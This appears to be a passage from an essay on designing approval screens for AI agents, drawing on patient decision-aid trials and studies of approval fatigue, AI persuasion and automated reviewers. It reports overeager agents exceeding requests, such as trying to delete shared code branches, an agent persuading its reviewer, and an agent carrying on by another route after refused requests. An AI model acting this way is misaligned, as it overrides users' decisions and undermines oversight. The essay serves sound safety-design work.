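Even the figure of a week is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google. He also points out that charts of task length usually show the length a model completes 50% or 80% of the time, so an agent can fail at a task well within its supposed range.

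Uncertain figures are a reason to allow some interaction. The shop owner could ask where an estimate came from, or change it and see whether the move still looks worthwhile. In Cheng's experiment, people who could change an applicant's details learned more about the admissions algorithm. But interaction helps the shop owner only with assumptions she can judge. She may know better than the agent how many customers would leave if they had to reset a password, but not how often a database transfer fails.

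### A description written by the system that proposes the action

Researchers and clinicians usually write patient decision aids, and they follow standards meant to limit bias. The shop owner's agent both proposes the move and describes it, which can matter even if the agent is honest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "overeager" agents that go beyond what users asked for to finish a task. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a program's code, and it tried to delete the shared copies as well.

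Evidence that AI can persuade people better than human experts do is a strong reason not to rely on an open chat with the agent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points out of 100 further than elite debaters did. In a separate study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

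The number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). A shop owner who asks her agent ten questions may therefore become more convinced without becoming better informed.

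When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that limiting length would reduce the risk, though the study's limits also changed how long people had to think between messages.

The effect on opinions fell within months from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again. This fading would do little to protect the shop owner, because the agent can move her accounts as soon as she agrees.

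The researchers had told these systems to persuade, but nobody has told the shop owner's agent to do so. Even with such instructions, chatbots in the HPV vaccine trial had no more effect than a page of official text. The danger is greatest if an agent has been rewarded in training for getting approval or instructed to get it.

Anthropic guards against this danger in its own automated reviewer, which checks the agent's actions in place of a person. It removes the agent's messages from the record the reviewer sees, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In tests, the reviewer did worse at catching overeager actions when the record included the agent's messages and the output of its tools. If the shop owner has only the agent's account, she is relying on the kind of text that Anthropic removes. A page built from a record of what the agent did, like the approval screens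 in Hossain's experiment, would be safer than one the agent wrote.

### A mistake that she can check

A well-informed man can accept or refuse the PSA test without making a mistake. The shop owner's decision also depends partly on preference, since she may prefer a familiar provider to a cheaper one. But whether the new provider can accept her customers' saved cards is a matter of fact. If the agent is wrong about that, approving the move is a mistake even if she knows exactly what she wants.

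This is a reason to let her inspect the evidence, for example by opening three transferred accounts and comparing them with the originals. People found more errors in worked maths solutions when the solutions were interactive, though the extra colour and summaries may have caused the improvement.

Checking is harder when a problem spans several steps. Hossain and colleagues included some violations that people could recognize only by connecting several of the agent's earlier actions. People approved seven of 30 such actions with a full log, and also seven of 30 when the screen stated the consequence.

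### Dozens of requests instead of one decision

Patients in the DiAMOND trial made one decision about one birth, whereas an agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. With the best screen in Hossain's experiment, the median decision took 33 seconds, so 100 requests at that pace would take 55 minutes. A half-hour decision aid is reasonable before an operation but not before every file change.

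People approve 97% of these requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate was 93% in an earlier Anthropic post.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. The same post describes a better test, an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

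These are the company's own figures, from a post promoting an automated reviewer as the replacement for such requests. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, which would explain part of the fall. Still, the testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could refuse three times as often and still approve most of them.

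People without a software background also approve a lot of actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who judged each action separately approved 40.3% of the actions that went too far. Fatigue can't easily explain this, because they had only 18 decisions. Some may have been happy with the extra help, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

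Another group in the same study set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. This cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but fewer requests didn't make people more careful. The agent carried out more of the excessive actions, about 60%, and in 133 of 148 cases the user had approved the action when asked.

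The subject of the request may matter more. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. People may read plans more carefully, or they may reject a plan because they want a small change. Either way, a plan gives them something they can understand and argue with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites similar evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

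A stream of requests is therefore a reason to use short, fixed pages for important decisions and to send few or no requests for trivial ones. It also makes the patient trials a poor guide to how well such a page will work the fiftieth time an approver sees it.

### Nobody else to ask

In most of the patient trials, people could talk to a doctor or midwife before anything happened to them. The shop owner may approve the move alone at ten in the evening. A page might help her more than it helps a patient, because women who already had the support of a specialist clinic gained almost nothing from a decision aid. But if she is alone, nobody will be there to notice if she misreads it.

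An automated reviewer can replace a clinician only in part. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the paid testers saw. In the company's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that users may have little or no control over such reviewers. Checking for dangerous actions also doesn't help the shop owner decide whether saving £60 a month is worth a week of complaints.

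### Three screens for the shop owner

The simplest screen is a fixed page with the options side by side. All the figures here are invented.

| | Stay | Move 50 accounts first | Move all 2,000 tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | None | None yet | £60 a month |
| Customers who must reset their password | 0 | About 3 of 50 | About 120 of 2,000 |
| Customers who lose their order history | 0 | 0 or 1 of 50 | About 20 of 2,000 |
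| Can she undo it? | Nothing to undo | Yes, the old accounts stay open | No, the old provider deletes its copy |

The middle column is the most useful part because it describes a trial move, which the agent never proposed. A trial would also replace some of the agent's estimates with real results. If one account in ten would lose its order history, a trial with 50 accounts would almost certainly reveal the problem. If only one in 100 would, there is a 61% chance that all 50 would transfer perfectly, so a clean result wouldn't rule out 20 losses in the full move.

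A second screen has the same page with optional detail and one question added. The shop owner can open a list of the data that won't transfer or see how the agent arrived at its figures. Before she can approve the full move, she has to answer whether she could get the old accounts back afterwards. If she answers yes, she sees a correction and the last row of the table again.

*Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, an article on the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, describes a related proposal by the researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. They want users to give their reasons before approving an action, though not for every trivial step. Either method can show that the approver has misunderstood the page, but not that the page is wrong. If the agent writes both the page and the correct answer, the approver could pass the test and still be misinformed.

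The third screen has only an open chat. She asks whether her customers will notice the change, and the agent correctly replies that most won't. She doesn't ask whether the old provider will delete its copy, so she never finds out. She is also unlikely to learn that she could move 50 accounts first.

| Element | What the patient research suggests |
|---|---|
| Options with their benefits and harms | Supported by large trials of whole decision aids |
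| Outcomes as frequencies | Supported as part of whole aids, not tested alone in these trials |
| A statement of what she can't undo | Not tested separately in these trials |
| Optional detail | Some support, mostly from comparisons between different trials |
| A question with a correction | Mixed results, mostly from imagined decisions |
| Open chat alone | Contradicted by trials of health advice, but not tested as a decision aid |
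| What happens if she doesn't answer | Not tested in these trials |

The first row has by far the strongest evidence. Zikmund-Fisher notes that other researchers have studied whether people understand risks more intuitively from frequencies than from percentages. The evidence on questions is mixed. A question with feedback helped in Okan's experiment, but the reflective tasks in the breast cancer experiment didn't. The result for open chat comes mainly from Bean's trial, in which people using a language model did no better than people using their usual sources.

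Whichever screen a designer chooses, people like the shop owner should try it before anyone relies on it. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* describes a medicine leaflet with a picture of a pregnant woman behind a red circle and slash. The picture was meant to warn pregnant women not to take the medicine, but some readers thought the medicine was a contraceptive.

### When nobody answers

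A patient won't be operated on just because she ignored a decision aid. But a designer could build an AI agent that goes ahead if the user doesn't reply within an hour. Features that make people give up on reviewing an action would then be dangerous as well as annoying, because the agent would act without their approval.

In Zikmund-Fisher's survey, about 3.5% of people left at the pages with finished graphics and 23.1% left at the pages with graphics to fill in. Suppose the same shares of 1,000 approval requests go unanswered, and 50 of the 1,000 requested actions would cause harm.

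| | Fixed page | Page with a demanding task |
|---|---|---|
| Requests nobody answers | 35 | 231 |
| If silence means approval: harmful actions that go ahead unanswered | 2 | 12 |
| If silence means refusal: useful actions that stop | 33 | 219 |

The demanding page might still be worth using if it made people much more careful. Suppose people who answer the fixed page catch half the harmful requests. If silence means approval, people who answer the demanding page would have to catch about 63% for the same total number to get through.

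If unanswered requests are refused, the comparison can mislead in the other direction, by making the demanding page look safer. When people catch half of the harmful requests they answer with either page, 24 harmful actions go ahead with the fixed page and 19 with the demanding one. The difference arises only because more requests go unanswered with the demanding page, which also stops 186 more useful actions.

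These numbers are only an illustration. The survey participants were volunteers imagining an illness, while the shop owner has a business to protect. The survey task also took much more work than answering one short question, so a comprehension check would probably lose fewer people.

For an action the approver can't undo, refusal is usually the safer default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause if the user doesn't respond, and that the request make this clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be reversed and asking for extra confirmation if it can't.

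Refusing by default works only if the agent obeys the refusal. One person in that study refused several requests and then watched the agent carry on by another route. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* argues that an approval should cover one specific request and expire if unused. If the shop owner approves a move to one provider on Monday, the agent shouldn't be able to use that approval to move to a different one on Friday.

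But refusal isn't always harmless. If the old provider closes on Friday, doing nothing could lose all 2,000 accounts. In that case, the page should state the deadline, and the agent should save a copy of the data and try to reach her again.

### Should we use the patient trials at all?

A sceptic could argue that these differences leave nothing worth transferring. The patient trials tested whether people absorb a correct summary, but the shop owner needs to notice when a summary is wrong, possibly after approving 50 harmless requests in a row. A page that teaches patients well might make her more likely to accept a false statement, because the page is clear and easy to believe. On this view, designers should ignore the patient trials and rely on experiments with people who approve agents' actions.

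The main reason to draw on patient trials is that they are among the largest bodies of randomized evidence on lay people deciding from expert summaries. Cochrane's review covers 107,698 people, many of them making real decisions about their own health. Hossain's experiment had 80 volunteers and Yan's had 113 participants, all judging simulated actions. Patients also have limited time, leave useful material unopened and sometimes feel better informed than they are. These problems don't depend on the subject being medicine, and some of them also appeared in the experiments with AI advice.

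This reply supports some conclusions better than others. Most of Cochrane's participants were in trials that compared an aid with usual care, so the large numbers support giving the shop owner a page of facts. Far fewer people took part in trials that compared interactive and static aids, and the best of those trials concerned a single yes-or-no decision about the PSA test. The patients read accurate leaflets, so however many took part, we can't learn from them how often the shop owner would catch a false one.

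The sceptic is therefore right about detecting errors, and designers need direct experiments on that. The patient trials still provide a sensible starting point for those experiments. Researchers who test a chat or an interactive approval screen should compare it with a good fixed page that contains the same facts, and count the people who never answer.
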